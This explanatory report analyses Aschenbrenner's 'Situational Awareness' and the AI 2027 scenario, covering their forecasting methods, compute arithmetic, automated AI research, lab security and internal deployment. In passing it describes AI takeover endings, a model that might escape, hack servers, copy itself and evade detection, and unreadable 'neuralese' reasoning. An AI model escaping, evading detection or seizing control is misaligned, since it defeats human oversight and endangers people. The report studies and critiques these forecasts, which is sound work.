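# Scenarios and Forecasts of Automated AI Research Inside the Labs, 2024 to 2025, and What Policy Took From Them

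## The essays and scenarios, their authors and the ideas they share

Leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies employ researchers to make each new model better than the last. They write code, run experiments on large clusters of chips and decide which experiment to try next. In 2024 and 2025 a small group of writers, some of them former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described what might happen once AI systems do this work themselves. In the two best-known accounts, a company uses its newest models to do AI research, its progress speeds up, and within about a year it has AI far beyond human ability. Officials read some of these texts, so it matters what kind of text each one is and how much its authors claimed for it.

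Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) extends trends in computing power and algorithms to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that matches people at most intellectual work) around 2027, and then to superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. He published it online in June 2024, including as a 165-page PDF; Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, put its length at 50,000 words. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an allegation that he had leaked sensitive documents. He then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which led Axios to warn that he was not a disinterested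 party. He said he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", the last of which readers cannot check.

*AI 2027*, which five authors published through the AI Futures Project on 3 April 2025, is a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The authors invented the company to avoid singling out a real one. The story starts in mid-2025, moves in steps of several months at first and month by month from January 2027, and forks into two endings. The human-resources association SHRM lists five research supplements of the same date, on computing power, timelines, takeoff (the passage from automated research to superintelligence), the goals of AI systems, and security. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* estimates that the story and supplements together are about the length of a small book.

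The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI and left in 2024, calling for more transparency from AI companies. His nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, forecasts the course of AI. Eli Lifland held first place on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, specialised in AI chips. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the other four authors' drafts to make them readable.

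Lifland told Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he wrote a first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024, over a year before publication. The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play governments, companies or AI systems in a crisis.

The supplement forecasting computing power came early and informed the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the plot by a year would have required a great deal of rewriting, and Lifland described them to Filan as mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning. The story's overall pace matched Kokotajlo's own estimate when the writing began, so the year 2027 did not come from a model whose output the story then illustrated.

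### The terms

*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of an AI system inside its own company, whether or not it releases the system. OpenBrain, for example, uses a model named Agent-1 for its own research while the public has only the older Agent-0, and releases Agent-1 once competitors have caught up with Agent-0. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the leading company will have a certain system "internally", so the milestone could pass without anyone outside the company knowing.

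AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a *superhuman coder* as an AI that can do the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. An *automated AI researcher* must also choose what to study. OpenBrain's Agent-2, for example, is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but it judges which experiments are worth the effort only as well as a scientist at the company's 25th percentile. A firm with thousands of copies of Agent-2 therefore still needs people to choose the problems they work on.

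*AI 2027* measures how much AI speeds up research with a *progress multiplier*, the number of times faster algorithms improve with AI than they would with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take to run, so halving the time spent typing code does not by itself give a multiplier of 2. It excludes progress from buying more chips. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms, so if spending on chips carries on as before, a multiplier of 1.5 makes AI as a whole improve about 1.25 times as fast (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5).

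A multiplier describes relative speed, but people easily misread it to mean that progress is unlimited. Suppose ordinary research halves the cost of training a given model every year, and five to ten halvings remain before physical limits and diminishing returns stop them. With a multiplier of 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days and reaches the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

An *intelligence explosion* is a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the research produces better AI that speeds it up further. In *AI 2027*, the latest Agent-1 doubles the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, which helps the company build Agent-2, and Agent-2 triples it. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on whether each improvement in AI adds more research capacity than the next,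 harder improvement requires.

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. They fit in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model, even if it was never released to the public. OpenBrain's weights take up several terabytes on a guarded server. *AI 2027* estimates that stealing Agent-1 would increase China's research speed by nearly 50%.

### Scenario, forecast and recommendation

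A forecast assigns a probability to an event and a date, and anyone can score it afterwards. A scenario describes one possible future step by step, with dates. The detail makes it more concrete but less likely to come true in full. For example, ten independent steps that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all happening. A recommendation concerns what someone ought to do, and it can be sound even if nobody follows it.

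Kokotajlo defended the story form in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He sees it as a complement to ordinary forecasting, because writing a possibility out in full can expose holes in the plot, or show that each step of a future that sounded absurd makes sense. Lifland pointed out a complication to Filan. If some startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always writes down the likeliest next month will never include one, although the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. A story made up only of likely steps therefore has too few shocks. But any particular shock an author adds will probably not happen, and Lifland expected critics to seize on it.

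*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess, not merely a plausible one. It names "predictive accuracy" as its goal and says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project said it had worked hard to fill the text with concrete, falsifiable predictions. Kokotajlo went further at the launch, predicting AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", as quoted in *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), The Star's reprint of a *New York Times* article.

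Yet the authors' median dates for the intelligence explosion, the years by which they thought it more likely than not, were later than 2027. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication and that the other authors' were later still. He suggested reading the text as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In November 2025 the authors added a note to the site explaining that 2027 had been their *modal* year, the most likely single year. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027 combined, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Readers who took the title as a flat prediction misread the authors' numbers, though Kokotajlo's launch statement gave them some excuse.

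Despite the disclaimer about recommendations, most readers will finish the two endings preferring one policy to the other. AI kills nearly everyone in the ending where the company races on, and people survive in the one where it slows down. But the authors did not offer the slowdown as a plan. Lifland told Filan that they had tried to write a more robust good ending and could not make one realistic, so the published version depends on luck. The team made its recommendation later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project describes as illustrating its advice to US policymakers. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) likewise treat Plan A as a proposal, not a prediction, in their podcast summary.

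Aschenbrenner openly mixed forecasts with recommendations. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", without giving a probability, and stated outright that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Other essays in the series have demands as titles, such as "Lock Down the Labs" and "The Free World Must Prevail". Readers have to judge from each sentence whether he is predicting a government project or asking for one.

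Foresight professionals use the word "scenario" more modestly. The European think tank CFG built its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold. The team discarded the inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant combinations among the 512 possible and grouped the rest into roughly ten types. It described the results as "not predictive" and meant them to help officials prepare for several futures at once.

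### The 2021 post behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* draws part of its authority from *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year history of the near future posted on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo wrote the entry for 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He complained that most stories start from an ending and work backwards. *AI 2027* adopted his method.

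In *What 2026 looks like*, chatbots set off a wave of hype in 2023, and the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. In 2024 the United States and China fight over chips with export controls. By 2025 developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer, in what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", where several AI components share a task. AI assistants finally work in 2026. AI-written propaganda also spreads until the internet splits into territories with separate censors.

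*AI 2027* credits Kokotajlo's earlier post with foreseeing chain-of-thought reasoning (models that write out intermediate steps), the gains from running models longer, sweeping chip export controls and $100 million training runs. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander also listed errors. Kokotajlo had predicted the export controls for 2024, but they came in late 2022. He had predicted that AI would reach human level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. The surge of propaganda he predicted did not arrive. Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that he had also overestimated how fast the industry would build new chip factories, and that he had wrongly expected developers to create agents by training language models on games. Developers used coding, mathematics and web research problems instead.

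An outside reader graded 35 of the predictions, covering 2022 to 2024, in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). The yearly grades add up to 19 right, nine ambiguous or partly right and seven wrong. The share that were fully correct fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. These grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after talking to Lifland, who was then working on *AI 2027*. Technical claims did better than claims about society, and this pattern is more useful than the total.

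That record is impressive for 2021, but it covers the easier part of the forecast, since the published post stops before AI takes over AI research. In a later comment under *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo said that his unfinished chapter for 2027 had ended in an AI takeover. The correct predictions therefore support his judgement about the gradual improvement of chatbots and agents, but they are much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion or how governments would react to one. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* contains more technological transitions than the earlier post and that one should generally expect it to be harder to get right.

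### The main texts by date

- June 2024: *Situational Awareness*, essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner.
- 15 October 2024: *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, article in *Time* by Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, in the publication list of the AI Futures Project.
- Before April 2025: *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, two scenarios that the AI Futures Project holds up as good examples.
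- 3 April 2025: *AI 2027*, scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen, Lifland and Dean, with five supplements.
- April 2025 (cutoff date of its content): *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, set of scenarios by CFG.
- 7 May 2025: Lifland's revision of the *Timelines Forecast*.

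## How "Situational Awareness" argues from trend lines to automated researchers

Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that AI models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and wrote that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". The lines project only an amount of computing power. He then has to infer what models trained with that much power could do, how many copies could run at once, and how much those copies would speed up research.

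### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner counts progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) describes the components of this progress as multiplicative, so their OOMs add up. If a company builds a cluster 100 times as powerful (2 OOMs) and finds algorithms that need a tenth of the computation (1 OOM), it can train a model as though it had 1,000 times the hardware (3 OOMs). This combined quantity is called *effective compute*.

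Companies had increased the computing power used to train their leading models by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or roughly threefold, for a decade and a half, mainly by spending more. For individual models, Aschenbrenner relies on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train GPT-2, released in 2019, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

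Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. The best data come from ImageNet, an image-recognition test, where the computation needed for a given score fell by about 0.5 OOMs a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, but its estimate had wider error bars and missed some recent gains because the leading companies had stopped publishing them. Aschenbrenner partly fills the gap with prices. GPT-4's price at release was about the same as GPT-3's, although GPT-4 was far more capable. He concedes that prices reflect the cost of running a model and may not track the cost of training one.

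| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" (outside the total) | Text predictor to chatbot | Chatbot to agent |

The trend rates fall short of Aschenbrenner's best guess of about 5 OOMs, a 100,000-fold increase. Half an OOM a year from each source adds up to 4 OOMs, or 10,000-fold, over the four years he counts. To reach 5, he needs either the 3 OOMs of computing power that he calls only plausible, or more time (GPT-4's release in March 2023 is nearly five years before the end of 2027). A difference of one OOM is small in a forecast that runs from 3 to 6, but his argument depends on repeating the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4,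 and 4 OOMs would fall just short of the 4.5 to 6 that separate those models.

Money and electricity limit how long the hardware trend can last. Aschenbrenner estimates that the largest training cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars around 2028 and over $1 trillion around 2030, when it would need more than 20% of US electricity production. He used to think it odd to single out the 2020s as the decade when AGI would arrive, but changed his mind when he decided that the real uncertainty is how many OOMs AGI requires, not how many years. Companies would get through about ten OOMs in that decade and then slow down, because spending could not keep multiplying and specialised chips offer large gains only once. He concluded that AGI will probably come soon if it requires no more than those ten OOMs, and otherwise might be a long way out.

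Companies could also run out of text to train on. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while a copy of much of the public internet, with duplicates removed, holds about 30 trillion. Academic work that Aschenbrenner cites found that reusing the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He expected companies to get around the shortage by having models practise on problems and learn from their mistakes, as a student works through a mathematics textbook instead of skimming it. He supported this with only the analogy and some optimism from insiders, and he admitted "a very real chance things stall out".

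### Unhobbling

More effective compute makes a model better at predicting text, but this alone does not make it a useful worker. Aschenbrenner uses *unhobbling* for changes that let a model apply abilities it already has. For example, letting a model write out its reasoning step by step can help it on mathematics problems as much as a tenfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI trained a small model on people's ratings of its answers, and raters then liked it as much as a model over 100 times larger without this training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-4's score on a set of agent tasks rose from 5% to nearly 40% with better follow-up training, tools and software to organise its work, while the underlying model stayed the same.

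Turning a chatbot into something like a remote employee would take three further changes. The model would have to absorb the background that a new hire picks up in the first month, use a computer as a person does, and work on a problem for much longer. Aschenbrenner quantifies only the last. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so going from the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently to several million, a gain of about 4 OOMs, would mean going from a few minutes of thought to months. A study of the board game Hex found that 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking can replace about 1 OOM of training. If language models followed the same rule, 4 OOMs of thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, though research lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of Hex.

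Unhobbling as a whole probably cannot be counted in OOMs, because each conversion holds for only one measure. A hundredfold gain in raters' preference is not a hundredfold gain in mathematics, and the two cannot be added. Some changes may have no equivalent in computing power at all. Making a model larger, for example, does not give it long-term memory. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that he could not put these gains on one scale, and he left them out of his total of 5. This makes the arithmetic simpler, but the argument is weaker than the graph suggests, because the OOMs he can count lead to a smarter chatbot, and an agent that carries out a project for weeks depends on the changes he left out.

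### What the school-age comparison measures

Aschenbrenner translates OOMs into ability by likening GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. About 5 OOMs and some unhobbling separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, so he expects another 5 OOMs and more unhobbling to bring a similar gain, to the level of a PhD or a leading expert.

He supports this with examples of models passing tests sooner than people expected. When researchers released the MATH benchmark, a set of problems from high-school competitions, in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of them. The best models reached 50% by mid-2022, far above what professional forecasters had predicted, and over 90% by 2024. These results are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure what AI will never do, but they don't establish how much more capable a model becomes with each OOM.

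Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the high-schooler comparison the argument's first "leap of faith". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AGI by 2027?*, objected that GPT-4 does some things better than a high-school student, some worse and "very few reliably". He would not hire it as a lifeguard or in a restaurant. The lifeguard example does not apply, since Aschenbrenner is talking about jobs that people can do remotely, at a computer. The point about reliability is much stronger. A model that gets 95% of the separate questions on an exam right earns a top grade, but in a research project later steps build on earlier ones. A worker who gets each step right 95% of the time, and never notices a mistake, will complete 50 steps without error only about 8% of the time.

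School ages also have no unit. They put three models in order, but they don't imply that the step from high-schooler to expert is as large as the step from preschooler to high-schooler, or that both require the same number of OOMs. Exam results are informative about a teenager because other abilities usually come with them. A student who passes calculus can also remember a conversation from last week, which GPT-4 could not do. Aschenbrenner knew that the model's abilities were uneven and attributed most of the gaps to hobbling. This makes the comparison very hard to refute, because successes count as evidence of the model's intelligence while failures can be attributed to hobbling that will soon be removed.

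The argument would be better without its comparisons of AI models to children. Aschenbrenner mentions that OpenAI found a smooth relationship between computing power and success on coding problems across six orders of magnitude. A similar curve for the tasks that AI researchers actually perform would have supported his conclusion directly. He did not have one in 2024, so although he extrapolated the growth in effective compute from data, his claim that it would be enough for an automated researcher was a judgement.

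### From one automated researcher to 100 million

"Situational Awareness" argues that AI would have to automate only one occupation, AI research, to start the feedback loop. AI researchers work at computers, so the loop could start without robots or biology laboratories. Aschenbrenner describes their job as reading the literature, thinking of questions, running experiments and interpreting the results, and he points out that some of the field's biggest advances were very simple changes to a model's design. Once a company has one automated researcher, it can make copies.

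"Situational Awareness" uses prices to estimate how many copies of an automated researcher could run at once. It projects that by 2027 the chips available for running models will be equivalent to tens of millions of A100s, an Nvidia chip that cost about $1 an hour. OpenAI charged about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, so $1 bought about 33,000 tokens. At that rate, thirty million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 in an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour corresponds to about 170 million people, which the essay rounds up to 200 million. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents" working day and night.

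The calculation rests on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that a much more capable model would cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo, for which Aschenbrenner offers some evidence from falling prices. The second is that 100 tokens of output are worth a minute of a researcher's thought, for which he offers little beyond introspection. Even if the second assumption inflates the result by a factor of 100, the estimate falls from 100 million researchers to one million, compared with a few hundred at a leading company. The exact number therefore matters less than the quality of the work. If the models are poor at choosing experiments, having more of them will mostly produce more poor experiments.

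Aschenbrenner also expects the company to run fewer, faster copies. By a formula from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, one model that runs k² times as fast can replace k³ copies. With k = 5, one model running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, so 100 million copies at 5 times human speed become roughly a million at 100 times human speed. This seems to count some of the speed twice, because he calculated the 100 million for copies running at human speed. At 5 times that speed, the same chips would run only 20 million copies, and applying the formula would leave about 160,000.

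"Situational Awareness" then claims that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into one year. Algorithms improve by 0.5 OOMs a year, so a decade of progress is 5 OOMs, and fitting it into one year requires research to go ten times as fast. Aschenbrenner calls this speedup conservative compared with a roughly million-fold increase in research effort, but he does not derive it.

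His claim that a millionfold increase in research effort would make progress ten times faster allows for severe diminishing returns. If the pace of progress rises with some power of effort, that power need only be one sixth, which means each doubling of effort makes progress about 12% faster. But the claim does not allow for a hard limit. If the pace depends on how many experiments the chips can run, extra researchers will only wait longer to run theirs.

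### The bottlenecks and his answers

Aschenbrenner considers limited computing power for experiments the most important obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He argues that automated researchers could use the same chips at least ten times as effectively. They could test ideas on small models, which by 2027 would mean models the size of GPT-4. He calculates that the training cluster could run 100,000 such experiments in a year. Automated researchers could also check their code exhaustively before running it and learn to predict which ideas would fail. Each gain in efficiency would free chips for more experiments.

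Unlike the number of experiments, the tenfold improvement does not follow from the OOM count. Its most concrete support is an informed guess by colleagues at AI companies, who agreed that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the computation needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10.

Aschenbrenner found his friend James Bradbury's version of the objection the most compelling. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury argued that if extra researchers were so valuable, the academics would contribute more, and that they do not because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner replied that only a few thousand of them are comparably good, that most had not worked on large language models, and that they lack the companies' unpublished know-how.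 But because academics lack both know-how and chips, we cannot tell from their record which shortage holds them back. As a counterexample, he also noted that Google DeepMind, which he said was rumoured to have more computing power for experiments than OpenAI, has not pulled far ahead.

Tasks that are hard to automate are another obstacle. If AI did 70% of a researcher's work instantly and people did the other 30% at their usual speed, the whole job would go only about 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do at least 90%. Aschenbrenner accepts this but argues that the last tasks would delay the speed-up by a couple of years. He sketches a slower path on which automated engineers with blind spots speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, systems that do over 90% of the job triple the pace in 2027–28, and the tenfold speed-up follows in 2028–29. These dates and multipliers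 are judgements that he does not derive.

Algorithms cannot improve forever, either. Aschenbrenner rules out another 25 orders of magnitude of progress because GPT-4 took around 10²⁵ operations to train, and that much improvement would cut the number to fewer than ten. He thinks 5 orders of magnitude are achievable because the field managed about that many in the past decade, current designs are crude, and people learn from far less data than models do. These are sensible reasons to expect room for improvement, but they do not show where the limit is.

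Aschenbrenner uses rough arithmetic to answer the objection that ideas get harder to find. According to this objection, each improvement takes more work as researchers use up the easy discoveries, so 100 million automated researchers might only maintain the old pace or cause a brief surge. Aschenbrenner notes that algorithms became 100 times more efficient in four years, or half an order of magnitude a year, while the relevant staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. If the next 100-fold gain lets a company run 100 times as many automated researchers, but the gain after that requires only ten times as many, the company will have more researchers than it needs and progress will accelerate. He adds that even if this feedback loop were not fully self-sustaining, a million-fold increase in research effort would produce a very large one-off gain.

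This calculation omits the growth in computing power for training, which was also about 100-fold over four years at Aschenbrenner's own trend rate. If computing power for experiments grew as fast, and experiments matter as much as he concedes elsewhere, then the improvement required both ten times the staff and up to 100 times the hardware. In an intelligence explosion driven by software, the staff multiplies but the hardware hardly changes. He can reply that better algorithms allow more experiments on the same hardware. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how much researchers and experiments each contribute, which his calculation does not estimate. He cites growth models by Tom Davidson and Carl Shulman and an analysis by Epoch AI that reach conclusions similar to his.

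### Locking down the labs

Anyone who steals an automated researcher gains a research workforce. Aschenbrenner wrote that the scenario that worries him most is China stealing such a model just before an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind, and it and the United States would race to superintelligence with no time for safety. He thought the companies were nowhere near ready to prevent such a theft. By his account, Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 3 would stop North Korea and level 4 would give some chance against the most capable states.

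Aschenbrenner considered protecting algorithmic secrets even more urgent than protecting weights. He reasoned that GPT-4's weights would not help China much and that nobody had yet built the model worth stealing, but researchers were already developing the methods that AGI would use. If algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, a lead of two to four years is worth 10 to 100 times the computing power. By comparison, he thought US export controls might triple what Chinese companies pay for computing power. He predicted that without much better security, the key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months.

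Aschenbrenner's evidence about security inside the companies is largely impressions: thousands of employees with access to important secrets, almost no background checks, and indiscreet talk at San Francisco parties. He also had a documented case, in which US prosecutors accused a Google employee of copying confidential files into Apple Notes, converting them to PDFs and uploading them to a private account. He was not a neutral witness, because he had himself been dismissed over an alleged leak. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account that he had only asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document.

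Aschenbrenner wanted data centres with no connection to outside networks and the physical protection of a military base. Researchers would need security clearances and work in rooms built for classified material, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran. The clusters that run models would need the same protection as those that train them, because they also hold the weights. He expected companies to complain that this would slow them down, and answered that the United States would be better off working at 90% of its current speed and keeping its lead than working at full speed and having everything stolen. A lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, would also leave time for safety work, such as a six-month delay during the intelligence explosion.

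He thinks companies could not secure the weights alone. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. Getting the risk below 10% would take something like a government project.

### The government project

Aschenbrenner had further reasons for expecting such a project, which he called "The Project". He expected superintelligence to be a decisive weapon, and he thought it absurd for a startup's chief executive to command one. He also thought ordinary regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changed every week. He nonetheless presented his main claim as a prediction of what the US government would do.

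"Situational Awareness" forecasts that AI systems will keep improving and earn technology companies over $100 billion a year. Somebody would demonstrate a frightening ability, such as autonomous hacking of critical systems, and perhaps the government would discover that Chinese spies had penetrated the companies. By 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI, and by 2027 or 2028 some form of that project would be under way. The companies might work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture, so the government would not have to nationalise them outright. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. The United States would develop superintelligence with close allies and offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if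 they gave up their own projects.

Aschenbrenner relies here on two historical analogies. In early 2020 US officials played down Covid, and within weeks Congress had appropriated over 10% of GDP. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Both cases are evidence that a late and enormous government response is possible, but they are poor evidence that it is likely, because he does not consider warnings that governments never acted on.

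Lawfare objected that a deadline this close can be used to justify almost anything, including nationalising companies, restricting foreign researchers and banning some large models. Such measures could stifle the collaboration needed to solve the remaining technical problems. That is a serious drawback if automated researchers are fifteen years away, but if they are three years away, waiting is the greater risk, because Aschenbrenner is probably right that secure data centres take years to build. His more modest proposals do not depend on AGI arriving by 2027. He noted that quantitative trading firms protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and AI companies could adopt similar precautions without a government project.

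## What happens inside the lab in AI 2027

Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. *AI 2027* depicts such a year inside the fictional company OpenBrain, which builds the models Agent-1 to Agent-5 and uses each one to develop the next. At most stages, the AI Futures Project gives a progress multiplier, the number of copies running and some account of who knows about them.

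| Date in the story | Model | What it can do | Progress multiplier | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems, fails at long tasks | 1.5 | OpenBrain, then the public |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Builds experiments almost as well as the best engineers | 3 | OpenBrain |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human | 4 | OpenBrain |
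| June 2027 | Agent-3, further trained | Does most of the research | 10 | OpenBrain |
| July 2027 | Agent-3-mini | Outperforms a typical OpenBrain employee | None given | The public |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, further trained | Also advises on company strategy | 25 | OpenBrain, with limited access for close allies |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 | OpenBrain |

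### From coding assistant to research workforce

OpenBrain trains Agent-1 in late 2025 and focuses on making it good at AI research, to outpace its American rivals and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. Agent-1 codes very quickly but fails at simple but long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. AI 2027 compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, and an updated version makes it twice as fast a year later.

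Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in January 2027. OpenBrain never finishes training it, and updates its weights every day using data generated by the previous day's version. The company also spends about $4 billion on people who record themselves solving long problems, enough to employ 20,000 people full-time for a year at $100 an hour. Agent-2 has only mediocre judgement about what to study, so every researcher at OpenBrain becomes the manager of a team of AI copies.

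With help from thousands of these copies, OpenBrain discovers two methods that it uses to build Agent-3 in March. The first is *neuralese*, in which the model feeds thousands of its internal numbers back into itself. These could carry over 1,000 times as much information as the words that 2025 models write and read back as they reason, since a word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 17 bits. But people cannot read the numbers as they would read a sentence. In the second method, OpenBrain lets a model think for longer, or runs many copies and keeps the best answers. It then trains a new version to reach the same answers with less computation, and repeats the process with that version. The Go-playing program AlphaGo improved in much the same way.

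Agent-3 is the story's superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. (A footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland implies 25,000 coders, because it allots eight copies to each coder where the main text allots four.) Together the copies equal 1.5 million coders, yet the multiplier is only 4, because they have to wait for chips to run their experiments and Agent-3 is still poor at choosing what to study. Research decisions take a long time to prove right or wrong, and there are few examples to learn from.

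OpenBrain then trains Agent-3 to correct that weakness, using exercises in which a thousand copies share a few hundred chips and are scored on their research results. By June the multiplier is 10. The company devotes 6% of its computing power to running 250,000 copies and 25% to experiments. Without any people, research would go half as fast. But when the best human researchers propose an idea, they are often told that the AIs tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising.

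In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times human speed, and OpenBrain makes a year's algorithmic progress every week. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the equivalent of 15 million human researchers. Aschenbrenner assumed 100 million and claimed only a tenfold speed-up, which he called conservative. The two accounts agree on the basic mechanism, yet AI 2027 has a speed-up five times as large with far fewer researchers. Part of the difference is that each copy of Agent-4 is better at research than any person. But the results depend much more on how much progress good researchers can make with a limited supply of chips than on the number of researchers.

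Most of the speed-up comes at the end. If each multiplier holds until AI 2027 gives another, the nine months from January to September contain roughly nine and a half years of ordinary algorithmic progress, ignoring diminishing returns. Two-thirds of that progress comes in August and September, after the last public release of a new model before the crisis.

### What OpenBrain releases, and why

OpenBrain decides whether to release its models largely in response to competition. It releases Agent-1 in early 2026 and Agent-1-mini, at a tenth of the price, in late 2026, both times as rivals are catching up. In January 2027 it has a comfortable lead and keeps Agent-2 to itself.

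OpenBrain gives safety as its reason for not releasing Agent-2 yet. Its safety team has found that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, but has not established that it would try. The narrator, however, puts "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks and adds in brackets that OpenBrain in fact wants to focus on its own AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland give more ordinary reasons in a footnote. Further training is still improving the model, so the company sees little point in turning it into a product yet, and a few months often pass between an internal result and a release.

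The danger is real in the story, but it does not explain OpenBrain's decision to withhold the model very well. A model that can escape could also escape from OpenBrain's own servers, where thousands of copies are soon working. Withholding it does protect the public from people who would use it for hacking, since it is only slightly worse at hacking than the best humans. But OpenBrain's next release is harder to reconcile with a concern about hacking.

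In July, rival companies release models that approach OpenBrain's automated coder from January and lobby for regulations to slow OpenBrain down. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini. This model is less capable than Agent-3 but costs a tenth as much to use, so OpenBrain can serve customers without taking many chips from its own research.

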